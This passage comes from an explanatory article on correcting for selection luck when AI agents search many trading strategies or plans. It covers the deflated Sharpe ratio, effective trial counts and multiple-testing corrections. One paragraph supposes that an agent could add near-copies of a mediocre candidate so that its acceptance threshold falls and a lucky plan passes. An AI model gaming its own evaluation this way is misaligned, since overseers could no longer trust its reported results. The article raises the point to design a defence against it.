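3. Compare each strategy's whole list of distances with every other strategy's list. Two strategies are close if they relate to all the others in similar ways.
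4. Sort the strategies into 2 groups, then 3, and so on up to N − 1, using a standard clustering algorithm with several random starts.
5. Give each strategy a score for how much closer it is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Choose the grouping with the highest average score relative to the spread of the scores.
6. If more than two groups are of below-average quality, cluster their members again and keep the new grouping if it is better.

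The method then combines each group into one strategy and measures the spread of the groups' Sharpe ratios. In simulations with 20 to 160 strategies, it often recovered the correct number of groups, with some outliers. The simulated strategies all came from distinct groups, so the test did not cover searches whose candidates have no clear boundaries between them. The method also can't return fewer than two groups.

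These estimates can differ widely from the number that matters for selection. The table compares three pools of 100 equally good plans and gives the expected maximum for each, measured in standard deviations of a single score's error.

| Pool | Kish formula | Participation ratio | Expected maximum | Independent trials with the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ideas, 20 identical versions each | 5 | 5 | 1.16 | 5 |
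| Every pair correlated at 0.19 | 5 | 22 | 2.25 | about 50 |
| 49 unrelated plans and 51 copies of another | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.25 | 50 |

Both formulas work for the five ideas. When all the plans are slightly alike, the Kish formula again gives 5, although luck raises the winner's score as much as it would for the best of about 50 independent plans. The error the plans share makes their average less precise, but much of each plan's error is still independent. In the pool with 51 copies, the copies dominate the results of both formulas even though 50 different plans are competing.

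### Measurements in agents' searches

Gençay calculated the effective number of trials in his language-model trading searches after the searches had ended. For about 100 trials, an eigenvalue-based measure gave 6 to 8 independent return streams, the Kish formula gave 10 to 32, and a count of distinct hypotheses gave 22 to 44. In his main searches, about 62% of GPT-4.1's candidates and about 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier candidate.

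Negative correlations may explain why the Kish counts are higher. Correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 average to zero, which the Kish formula treats as independence. The eigenvalue-based count, the participation ratio, uses squared correlations, which do not cancel. That count may be too low for judging luck. If one strategy always gains what another loses, the participation ratio counts them as one. But luck that hurts one helps the other, so the better score averages 0.80 standard deviations above the truth, compared with 0.56 for two independent strategies.

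Prompts can be even more alike. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) tested pools of 105 to 111 prompts with two small language models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic. The study estimated the effective number with the participation ratio and by finding how many independent draws would reproduce the observed selection gap. Both methods gave roughly 1.5 to 3.5.

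Such low effective numbers are hard to reconcile with the inflation the study measured on one task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The score of the best of 100 prompts, tested on 100 items, was inflated by 8.8 points. A score on 100 pass/fail items has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the best of three or four independent draws would be inflated by only about 5 points on average. The effective numbers therefore probably understate the effect of luck on at least that task.

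The prompts that a language model wrote from scratch were the least diverse. Their effective number was 2 to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations. Group size may explain part of this difference, because an effective number can't be lower than one, so a small group always has a fairly high percentage.

The same study compared six ways of reporting the winner's score. A correction based on the effective number had less bias and a smaller average squared error than one based on the raw number. The raw-number correction overshot so far that it was worse than no correction. In the five-idea example, if all the plans are equally good, the winner's score is about 8 points too high. A correction for 100 independent plans subtracts 17 points, which leaves the estimate 9 points too low.

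### Which count to use

That example assumes the evaluator knows the typical size of the error in a single score. Many corrections, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, use the observed spread of the candidates' scores instead. This changes which count of trials is right, because an error that all the candidates share does not add to the spread.

In the pool where every pair has a correlation of 0.19, the observed spread is about 0.90 of a single score's standard deviation. Multiplying it by 2.51, the expected maximum for 100 independent trials, gives the correct figure of 2.25. An evaluator who used the Kish count of 5 would correct for the correlation twice and get 1.05. But the pool of five ideas has the same average spread, so the raw count gives 2.25 there too, about twice the correct 1.16. The raw count therefore works when all the candidates are slightly alike, while the number of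 groups is better when they form tight clusters. López de Prado and Lewis avoid mixing the two methods by using the groups for both the count and the spread.

Gençay objects to using an effective number while a search is still running, because the agent could lower it. Suppose an agent has tested 50 unrelated plans and then adds 50 near-copies of one with an average score. The best plan's score owes as much to luck as before, but the Kish count drops from 50 to about 4. The copies also reduce the spread of the scores. A threshold based on the Kish count and the spread would fall from 2.25 to about 0.7 standard deviations, and a merely lucky plan could easily pass it. Using the raw count, the threshold would fall only to about 1.8. Rejecting exact duplicates does not solve this, because a trivial edit turns a copy into a new candidate.

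He therefore uses the raw count during the search, then calculates the effective number once at the end and reports it beside the result. Using the raw count raised his thresholds by 0.19 to 0.36 in annual Sharpe ratio. That difference could make some strategies with real merit fail, but he could not measure how many because his experiments included no strategy known to work.

The choice of count matters most when the effective number of trials is small. Reducing the count from 100 to 50 lowers the expected maximum by 0.26 standard deviations, while reducing it from 5 to 2 lowers it by 0.60. An evaluator who can rerun the whole search can measure the inflation directly, without either count.

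### What published results disclose

These estimates are impossible if nobody reports the trials. López de Prado and Lewis write that financial researchers commonly hide, underreport or fail to track them, for reasons that range from negligence to fraud. Outsiders then have to guess how many trials there were. A research summary from the CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment analysts, lists this as a limitation of one correction method.

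Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, measured disclosure in 91 papers on trading with language models, of which 75 contained a trading test. He registered his hypotheses and coding rules in advance. Of the 75 papers, 39 did not discuss the number of trials, 6 only mentioned the issue, 23 reported a count, and 7 reported a result adjusted for it.

These figures were better than Zhang had predicted, but 13 of the 23 counts were for repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Such runs show how much a result varies by chance, not how many alternatives the researchers tried. Only 17 papers, or 23%, gave the size of their search or adjusted for it.

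Language models did the coding, and a script checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the paper. A second round of coding on 18 papers agreed with the first on disclosure in 89% of cases. The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also sells research tools in this area. He proposes that every paper state how many strategies, prompts or configurations its authors searched and report a statistic that corrects for that number.

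Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, give an example of fuller disclosure. Their agents produced 852 portfolios of Chinese shares. The researchers ranked the portfolios on one period and measured them on another that the search had not used. The top 20 had a median Sharpe ratio of +0.71 on the held-out period, before trading costs. The paper also reports the median for all 852, which was −0.23.

Both medians come from held-out data, so the difference between them suggests that the ranking contained some real information rather than inflation, although the correlation between the portfolios' ranks in the two periods was only 0.19. The inflation appears in the top 20's Sharpe ratios from the period used to choose them, which were between 1.50 and 1.98. Their held-out median was less than half of what those ratios implied. Li and colleagues also report that, in the held-out period, the top-ranked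 portfolio reached only +0.25, the top five a median of +0.26 and the top ten a median of +0.48. A paper that reported only the top 20 would have given the most favourable of these figures.

Undisclosed trials can also affect the rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies had tested several private variants of a model there and published only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points, enough to turn an even contest into one the model wins about 57% of the time. Some of that gain could be real if the variants differ in quality, and the rest is luck. Only a handful of companies knew private testing was possible, so their chosen variants competed with models whose developers had submitted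 a single version.

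## The deflated Sharpe ratio and its equivalent for plans

An evaluator who knows how many trials a search ran and how widely their scores varied can set a threshold for the winner to beat. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents the best-known threshold of this kind for trading strategies. Its measure corrects for selection and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and evaluators commonly require at least 0.95.

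### The error in a single Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is an estimate, and its typical error shrinks as the record gets longer. If a strategy has no real advantage and its returns are independent and normally distributed, its annual ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data, which gives 1 after one year and 0.45 after five. Such a strategy has a 16% chance of showing an annual ratio above 1 after one year, and a 1.3% chance after five. Bailey and colleagues point out that recording returns more often does not reduce this error under these assumptions. Five years of daily returns contain no more evidence about the ratio than five years of monthly ones.

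Real returns often don't follow a bell curve. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes, for example, collects a small premium on most days and very occasionally loses a large amount. In a sample without a crash, its average return is high and its standard deviation is low, so its Sharpe ratio looks excellent. Two statistics describe the shape of such returns. Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common (fat tails). López de Prado (2017) explains in *The Sharp Razor* that the ordinary Sharpe ratio overstates the skill behind returns with negative skew and fat tails because it uses only their average and standard deviation.

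The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced, allows for both features:

PSR(SR*) = Φ[ (SR̂ − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR̂ + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR̂²) ]

- SR̂ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period. For daily returns, it is the annual ratio divided by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days.
- SR* is the ratio to beat, in the same units.
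- T is the number of returns.
- γ₃ is the skewness of the returns and γ₄ is their kurtosis.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the strategy's Sharpe ratio and SR*, measured in standard errors. Negative skew and high kurtosis increase the denominator, so the same difference amounts to fewer standard errors.

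*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, works through the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.157. The fraction's denominator is √(1 + 0.47 + 0.06), or 1.24, compared with 1.01 for normal returns. The strategy is still 4.5 standard errors above a benchmark of zero, and its probabilistic Sharpe ratio is almost exactly 1.

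### The threshold for the best of many

The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the same formula but replaces SR* with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The symbol γ without a subscript is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and is unrelated to skewness. The number e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The part in square brackets approximates κ, the expected maximum from the earlier sections. For 100 trials it gives 2.53, compared with an exact value of 2.51.

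In the blog post's example, the strategy was the best of 100 whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, so the threshold is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. The strategy's ratio is only 1.28 standard errors above that threshold, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. With normal returns it would have been 0.94. The strategy therefore fails the 0.95 standard, although its result looked certain as a single test.

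The post wrongly concludes that the strategy has a 90% chance of a positive Sharpe ratio. The probabilistic ratio is one minus a p-value, as described in jsharpe (2026), an open-source library for these calculations. This ratio measures how unusual the result would be if the true ratio were only SR*. The chance that the strategy works also depends on what share of similar strategies work. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading of p-values among five common errors.

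A strategy that someone specifies before seeing any results has a threshold of zero, because a worthless strategy's result is zero on average. (The approximation for κ is meant for large N and breaks down at N = 1, so software has to set the threshold to zero directly.) With five years of normal returns, a strategy named in advance needs an annual ratio of about 0.74 to reach 0.95. The best of 100 needs about 1.87, even if the trials are spread no more widely than chance would produce. Gençay sees this as a reward for stating a hypothesis in advance instead of searching for one.

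Calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio requires a good record of the search. Li and colleagues calculated only the threshold for their 852 portfolios because they had stored each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not the returns needed to calculate skewness and kurtosis. They treat the threshold as an upper bound because the formula assumes independence and the portfolios were correlated.

### Minimum backtest length

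Bailey and colleagues also turned the calculation around to ask how many years of data a search needs. If the true ratios are all zero, the best of N strategies over y years has an expected annual ratio of κ/√y. Setting this equal to a target ratio and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

minimum years ≈ (κ / target)²

With five years of data, testing more than 45 independent strategies is expected to produce at least one with an annual Sharpe ratio above 1, even if all of them are worthless. The limit rises to a hundred strategies with 6.4 years of data and a thousand with 10.6.

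A backtest that meets the minimum length can still produce a high Sharpe ratio by chance. After 45 trials of worthless strategies on five years of data, the best ratio exceeds 1 about 44% of the time. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also warns against confusing the minimum backtest length with the minimum track record length, which is the amount of data needed to show that one strategy's ratio is significantly above zero and doesn't account for the number of trials.

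### Revisions since 2014

López de Prado and his new co-authors have since extended the error formula to serially correlated returns, where one period's return helps to predict the next. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections* lists the equations from the working-paper version, *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*. In its example, a hedge fund has 24 monthly returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.456, strong negative skew, fat tails and a correlation of 0.2 between successive months. The ratio's standard error is 0.379, compared with 0.214 under the usual assumption of independent normal returns. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives another formula for markets in which turbulent days tend to follow one another.

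Another change in the list matters more for searches. The 2014 measure divides the winner's lead over the threshold by the standard error of a single strategy. But across searches, the best of 100 independent results has a standard deviation only 0.43 times that of a single result, and the revised measure uses this smaller figure. The 2014 measure is therefore far stricter than it looks. If all 100 strategies are worthless and independent, a reader would expect the winner to reach 0.95 in 5% of searches. It does so in about 0.15% under the 2014 measure and about 6% under the revised one.

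### An agent's search for trading strategies

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to an AI agent's own searches for trading strategies. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading the stocks of large American companies, guided by a rotating list of 20 hints such as momentum and low volatility. The system tested them on 2017–2021 data with realistic trading costs and kept 2022–2025 data hidden from the search. It logged 102 trials.

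The best strategy was contrarian and ranked shares monthly by recent price movements and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, which implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Five years of data give a standard error of about 0.45, so the strategy was a little over one standard error above the threshold. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below 0.95. In the hidden years its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% in total while the equal-weighted shares earned 40.8%.

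Gençay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, whose best strategy lost 29% in the hidden years. He also ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1. The table compares the results with two passive investments, which required no search.

| Strategy | Trials | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's best | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
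| Claude Sonnet 5's best | about 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Winners of five short GPT-4.1 searches | 18 each | not given | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| All shares, equally weighted | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| S&P 500 index fund | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The passive investments pass because each counts as a single trial. When Gençay instead applied the agent's count of 102 trials to them, they scored only 0.45 and 0.31 on the same returns. In a separate experiment with exchange-traded funds, he held back the data from 2017–2025. Over those nine years, the index fund had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 and an equal mix of 39 funds had 0.71, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The agent's best strategy for the same funds fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

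Stating a strategy in advance doesn't make it work. Gençay also tested a trader's existing rules for gold as a single trial. They earned 34% from 2007 to 2016 and scored 0.85, then lost 13% over the next nine years while gold returned 257%.

The five short searches are harder to interpret. All five winners made money in the hidden years, with Sharpe ratios close to those of the passive investments, yet none passed. The five results are not independent, because the strategies came from one family and three were nearly identical. Four years is also too short to show whether the strategies work, since the standard error of an annual ratio is then about 0.5. By Gençay's calculation, it takes about eleven years of new data to distinguish a true ratio of 0.6 clearly from zero. The measure may therefore have rejected a useful strategy.

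The 0.86 also depends on the formula. With the revised measure and roughly normal returns, the same winner would score about 0.99 and pass. Its later collapse is consistent with the lower score from the older, stricter version, but a single case can't show which version is better calibrated. The strategy may have been lucky from the start, or it may have had a real advantage that faded after 2021.

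In his November follow-up, Gençay had the agent accept a strategy during the search only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded the threshold. This rule is easier to pass than a deflated ratio of 0.95, and the earlier winner would have passed it, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21. Even so, 36 of 37 searches ended with no accepted strategy. The best of about a hundred worthless but independent trials would have beaten its expected value more than 40% of the time. The threshold was probably too high for these searches, which fits the finding that their candidates contained only six to eight independent return streams.

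### From Sharpe ratios to success rates

Pass/fail tasks are simpler than returns in one respect. The number of tasks and the success rate determine the standard error, so no adjustment for skewness or kurtosis is needed. In the running example, 100 plans succeed on 60% of tasks on average, and the system tests each plan on its own 50 tasks. A score has an error of 6.93 points, while the observed scores have a standard deviation of 8.54 points because the plans also differ in quality. These figures give two possible thresholds:

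- using the error alone: 60 + 2.53 × 6.93 = 77.5%
- using the observed spread: 60 + 2.53 × 8.54 = 81.6%

A winner that passes 41 of 50 tasks scores 82%, with a standard error of 5.4 points. Its deflated score under the 2014 formula is 0.79 with the lower threshold and 0.53 with the higher one.

The difference comes from the null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. The natural null hypothesis here is that all 100 plans are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. If that were true, the observed spread would also be about 6.93 points and the thresholds would agree. When the plans really differ in quality, the observed spread includes the differences that the search was meant to find, which raises the threshold calculated from it.

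Testing each plan on more tasks can't fix this. If the system gives each plan 400 tasks instead of 50, the error falls to 2.4 points, and the winner has an average score of 74% and an average true value of 71%, well above the average plan's. The error-only threshold drops to 66%, so the winner passes easily. But the threshold based on the observed spread is 74%, about the same as the winner's expected score, so a typical winner would still get a deflated score of only about 0.5. The problem is smaller in finance, where most candidates are close to worthless. In Gençay's main search, the implied spread of 0.48 was hardly wider than the 0.45 expected from error alone.

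*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses the error-only version because most of the 545 trials in its ledger had results that were not Sharpe ratios, so their spread would have been meaningless. With only 139 test days, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, far above that of any strategy in the study.

Evaluators of plans should therefore usually estimate the spread of scores from the measurement error, and use an effective number of trials if the plans are near-copies. For pass/fail tasks, they can also calculate the probabilities exactly instead of using the approximation. If all 100 plans truly succeed on 60% of tasks, the chance that at least one passes 41 or more of 50 is 7.3%, and the chance that at least one passes 42 or more is 2.3%. A winner that passes 42 tasks meets a 5% standard for the search as a whole, although the 2014 formula gives it a deflated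 score of only 0.89.

The average of the candidates isn't always the right value to beat. A trading strategy has a natural baseline of zero, since an investor can earn the risk-free rate without it, but no single success rate is the right baseline for every plan. A company that already has a plan with a 70% success rate wants to know whether the winner beats it. If the null hypothesis is that all 100 candidates have a true success rate of 70%, the threshold rises to 86%. This test is harsh because most of the candidates are worse than the existing plan and had little chance of winning by luck. Running the winner and the existing plan on the same new tasks would answer the company's question more directly.

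Whether a plan passes the threshold also doesn't show how good it is. The shrinkage formula corrects the score of the 82% plan to about 67.5%, whichever threshold the evaluator uses.

### Does the method carry over?

Gençay argues that any agent that searches for solutions and reports its best result has the same problem. For a coding agent, he suggests measuring performance on hidden tests and judging it against the number of patches the agent scored on visible tests. For an agent that ranks scientific hypotheses, he suggests controlling the false discovery rate over every hypothesis it scored. He has not tested these ideas outside finance. Bailey and colleagues had already written in 2014 that their method suits any performance measure, but their examples use the Sharpe ratio. Hu and Tang's formula predicted the average inflation well for self-improving prompts, which supports the underlying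 arithmetic but doesn't show that a deflated score of 0.95 is a good standard for plans.

The argument for applying the deflated Sharpe ratio to plans rests on the assumptions that a search contains many comparable trials, that someone knows how many there are, that the errors in the scores are noise, and that future tasks will resemble past ones.

Comparable trials are common when an agent varies a prompt and much rarer when it considers different kinds of action. A hospital's agent might judge a new staff rota by waiting times and a new booking system by cost, and those scores have no common spread. Gençay concedes a milder form of the problem in his own searches, where the formula treats all strategies as draws from one population even though they came from 20 different hints. An evaluator can convert each result into a p-value against its own null hypothesis, since p-values from different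 measures can be corrected together. This works only if each plan has been tested enough to give a meaningful p-value.

A ledger gives the number of trials, but a reasoning model may consider and reject a dozen plans in its own text before it submits one. The rejected plans were never tested, so they can't inflate the submitted plan's test score. But they can inflate the model's own forecast, because the model may have picked the plan it was most overoptimistic about. The evaluator should therefore rely on the test score rather than the forecast. Moderate errors in the count, such as those from an incomplete ledger, matter little.

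The assumption about errors is less secure. A simulator that underestimates how customers react to a price rise will favour the same plans on every run. The standard error doesn't capture this mistake, because it measures only how much scores vary between runs. The same problem occurs in trading, where Gençay's planted strategy that used the next day's prices got a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. The method was designed only to correct for selection among noisy scores, so a high deflated score means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

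Future tasks may resemble past ones more closely outside finance than within it. A good refund procedure keeps working when other companies adopt it, whereas a profitable trading strategy can stop working as competitors copy it. Still, a plan tested on ordinary weekday requests may fail during the holiday season, and adjusting for the number of trials wouldn't reveal this. The evaluator needs test tasks from the conditions in which the plan will be used.

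Developers also often need these corrections less than financial researchers, who rely on them partly because they have to wait years for new data. A developer can often collect 200 more customer requests in a day. Testing only the winning plan on them gives an estimate free of selection bias, with a standard error of about 3 points, regardless of how many plans the agent tried. A threshold based on the number of trials is more useful when new tests are hard to run, for example when each takes a week of laboratory work or a specialist's time.

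### Plans that can be tried only once

A company that asks an agent for 100 plans to merge two offices will carry out one of them, once, and never learn how the other 99 would have turned out. A trading strategy also plays out only once, but it produces a return every day, and the deflated Sharpe ratio formula uses those returns to estimate the standard error. A one-off plan produces a single outcome, after the decision. Before then, the company has only scores from a simulator or from a judge, which may be a person or a language model.

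Such a score contains two kinds of error. A judge gives slightly different scores when asked about the same plan again, and averaging repeated scores evens out this variation. But the judge may also consistently overrate a plan, perhaps because it is confidently written or leaves out awkward details, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

Suppose 100 plans have true values with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The judge's consistent bias varies across plans with a standard deviation of 8 points, and its scores for the same plan vary between readings with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging ten readings per plan reduces this random variation to 1.9 points. The averaged scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 8² + 1.9²), or 9.6 points, and the winner leads the average plan by about 24 points, of which only 6.5 reflect a difference in true value.

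An evaluator who measured the error by comparing repeated readings would set the threshold at 2.53 × 1.9, or just under 5 points above the average. The winner would clear it by 19 points and receive a deflated score of almost exactly 1. More readings would make the error look smaller but remove almost none of the inflation. The correction fails because it requires the full error in the judge's scores, which the evaluator can't measure using the judge alone. Rerunning a simulator with different random numbers has the same limitation if the simulator's assumptions about the world are wrong.

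A second judge can help. If its biases were unrelated to the first judge's, its score for the winning plan would be right on average. But judges tend to share biases. If the two judges' biases in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the second judge would put the winning plan about 13 points above the average, still twice the plan's true lead.

If the organisation recorded its past decisions, an evaluator can check more directly by having the judge score earlier plans and comparing those scores with what happened. In the example, a plan that scores 10 points higher is on average 2.7 points better, so the winner's lead should shrink from 24 points to 6.5. Estimating what fraction of a score difference is real takes many past plans of a similar kind, and twenty office moves would leave the estimate very uncertain.

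Parts of a one-off plan can sometimes be repeated. A company can rehearse a database move on a copy, or relocate one team before the rest, and measure the errors in those trials. If a plan has no repeatable parts and no comparable history, the company can still use the judge's scores to choose between candidates, but it has no sound basis for turning the winning score into a probability of success.

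## Tests that compare all the candidates at once

The deflated Sharpe ratio requires the number of trials and the spread of their scores, both of which are hard to estimate when the candidates are similar. If every plan has run on the same tasks, an evaluator can instead calculate the correction from the results on each task.

### The table of results

These tests need a table with one row per task and one column for every plan the agent scored, including the ones it dropped. Another column holds the results of a baseline, such as the plan already in use. Each cell holds a pass or a fail, or one day's return if the candidates are trading strategies.

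The evaluator first subtracts the baseline's column from every other column. A plan's column then has +1 for each task that the plan passes and the baseline fails, −1 for the reverse, and 0 when the two results match. The average of the column is the plan's margin over the baseline.

Suppose the existing plan passes 140 of 200 tasks and a new plan passes 154. The new plan passed 26 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 12 that the old one passed. It leads by 7 percentage points with a standard error of 3.0 points, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat the runs as unrelated, which would raise the standard error to 4.4 points and the p-value to about 0.06. Comparing the plans task by task gives a smaller standard error because it removes the variation in task difficulty, which affects both plans alike.

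In trading, the equivalent step is to subtract the market's return. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted strategies with a real advantage in simulations based on Chinese exchange-traded funds, where the market's daily swings were about three times as large as the strategies' own noise. A set of checks rejected every candidate when applied to raw returns, even when the planted advantage was four standard errors. The same checks accepted a genuine strategy in 98% of runs at that strength when applied to returns minus the market average. Zheng warns that the mistake of testing raw returns is easy to miss, because it looks as if the search found nothing.

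### Three corrections for a list of p-values

The simplest corrections use only one p-value per plan. The procedures below limit an error rate to 5% when an agent has tested ten plans against a baseline.

- Bonferroni: divide 0.05 by the number of tests, and accept every plan whose p-value is no higher than the result.
- Holm (1979): sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its limit and accept only the plans before it.
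- Benjamini–Hochberg (1995): sort the p-values in the same way, and give the plan in position k a limit of 0.05 × k/10. Find the last plan whose p-value is within its limit. Accept that plan and every plan before it.

The table shows the six smallest p-values. The other four plans have p-values of 0.09, 0.27, 0.48 and 0.81, and fail under all three procedures.

| Plan | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
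|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six plans would pass. Bonferroni accepts A and B, Holm adds C, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts A to E. Plan D passes Benjamini–Hochberg although its p-value is above its own limit, because plan E, further down the list, is within its limit.

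Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive. Holm can relax its limits because if plan A really is better than the baseline, only nine plans could still produce a false positive. Holm accepts every plan that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted plans.

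Bonferroni and Holm work however the p-values are correlated because they allow for the worst case, which can make them stricter than necessary. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, give the extreme example of candidates whose p-values are all identical. There is then only one chance of a lucky result, so no correction is needed, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates. Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee originally assumed independent p-values, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence.

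### The Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, found a way to use the correlations between candidates instead of assuming the worst. His test estimates how large the best margin would be by luck alone. For pass/fail tasks, it works like this:

1. Calculate every plan's margin over the baseline, and note the largest.
2. Draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all. Copy each chosen task's whole row, with the results of every plan.
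3. Recalculate every plan's margin on the new set of tasks, and subtract its original margin. The remainder is an example of the error in that plan's score.
4. Record the largest of these errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of recorded errors that are at least as large as the margin from step 1.

The test needs to estimate the margins that luck alone would produce if no plan were better than the baseline. Without the subtraction in step 3, the resampled margins would also include any real advantage the plans have.

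Copying whole rows preserves the correlations between plans, so nobody has to estimate an effective number of trials. If two plans pass and fail the same tasks, their errors are identical in every resample, and the second plan never raises the maximum. In the earlier example of five ideas in 20 identical wordings each, every resample has at most five distinct errors among the 100 candidates. With normal errors of equal size, the winner would need a margin of about 2.3 standard errors to pass at the 5% level, compared with 3.3 under a Bonferroni correction for 100 trials.

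White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of the S&P 500 share index. He took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, combined them three at a time into 3,654 forecasting models, and tested the models on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a simple forecast based on the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, but 0.20 under the Reality Check, so such a search would often produce a result this good by luck.

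A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given the maximum p-value of 1. About 60 independent models would have been enough to raise the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.20, which shows how similar the 3,654 were. White also plotted the p-value over the course of the search. It fell whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, or stayed flat when the new models were close to earlier ones.

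The method works well with a trial ledger. If the system draws its 1,000 sets of tasks once at the start, it only has to store the best margin so far and, for each set, the largest error so far. It can then add a new plan without going back to the earlier plans' results. White notes that researchers in different places could therefore continue one another's search.

The resampling has to match how the data arose. Successive days in a market may be related, so White draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single days. Likewise, if 200 customer requests come from only 40 customers, the evaluator should draw customers and keep each one's requests together.

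The test also treats the list of candidates as fixed, which is a more serious limitation for AI agents. An agent that reads its scores before writing the next plan would have written different plans if chance had given it different scores. The table has no columns for those plans, so the test can understate the effect of luck.

### When many candidates are hopeless

The Reality Check becomes too strict when a search includes many bad plans. A plan that succeeds on 20% of tasks has almost no chance of beating a 70% baseline by luck. But step 3 removes its 50-point deficit and treats it as equal to the baseline, so its random errors can still determine the maximum. These errors are also larger than a good plan's, because its results differ from the baseline's on more tasks.

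Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) makes two corrections. It divides each margin by its standard error, so a plan with erratic results can't dominate the maximum. It also keeps the deficits of clearly inferior plans, which for 200 tasks are those more than about 1.8 standard errors below the baseline. These plans stay in the table but hardly ever produce the largest value.

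The difference can determine whether the result is statistically significant. Suppose an agent tests 100 unrelated plans, of which 90 are far worse than the baseline and ten are about as good, and the best plan beats the baseline by 2.9 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.17 if all 100 plans count toward the maximum, but about 0.02 if only those ten do.

### Finding several winners

White's and Hansen's tests assess only the best candidate. An evaluator who wants to know which of the others also beat the baseline can use Romano and Wolf's procedure. It finds the margin, in standard errors, that the largest error exceeds in only 5% of resamples, and accepts every plan whose margin over the baseline is above that threshold. It then removes the accepted plans and recalculates the threshold, which is usually lower because fewer plans remain. The procedure stops when a round accepts no new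 plans. It improves on White's Reality Check as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's.

Romano and Wolf used their procedure to test which of 105 hedge funds had beaten the risk-free rate, based on monthly returns from January 1992 to March 2004. Six funds passed in the first round and a seventh in the second. When they didn't divide by standard errors, no funds passed, because a few very volatile funds set the threshold for all the others. Deleting the five most volatile funds lowered that threshold from 2.12% a month to 1.48%. None of the ten funds with the highest average returns was among the ten with the highest returns relative to their standard errors.

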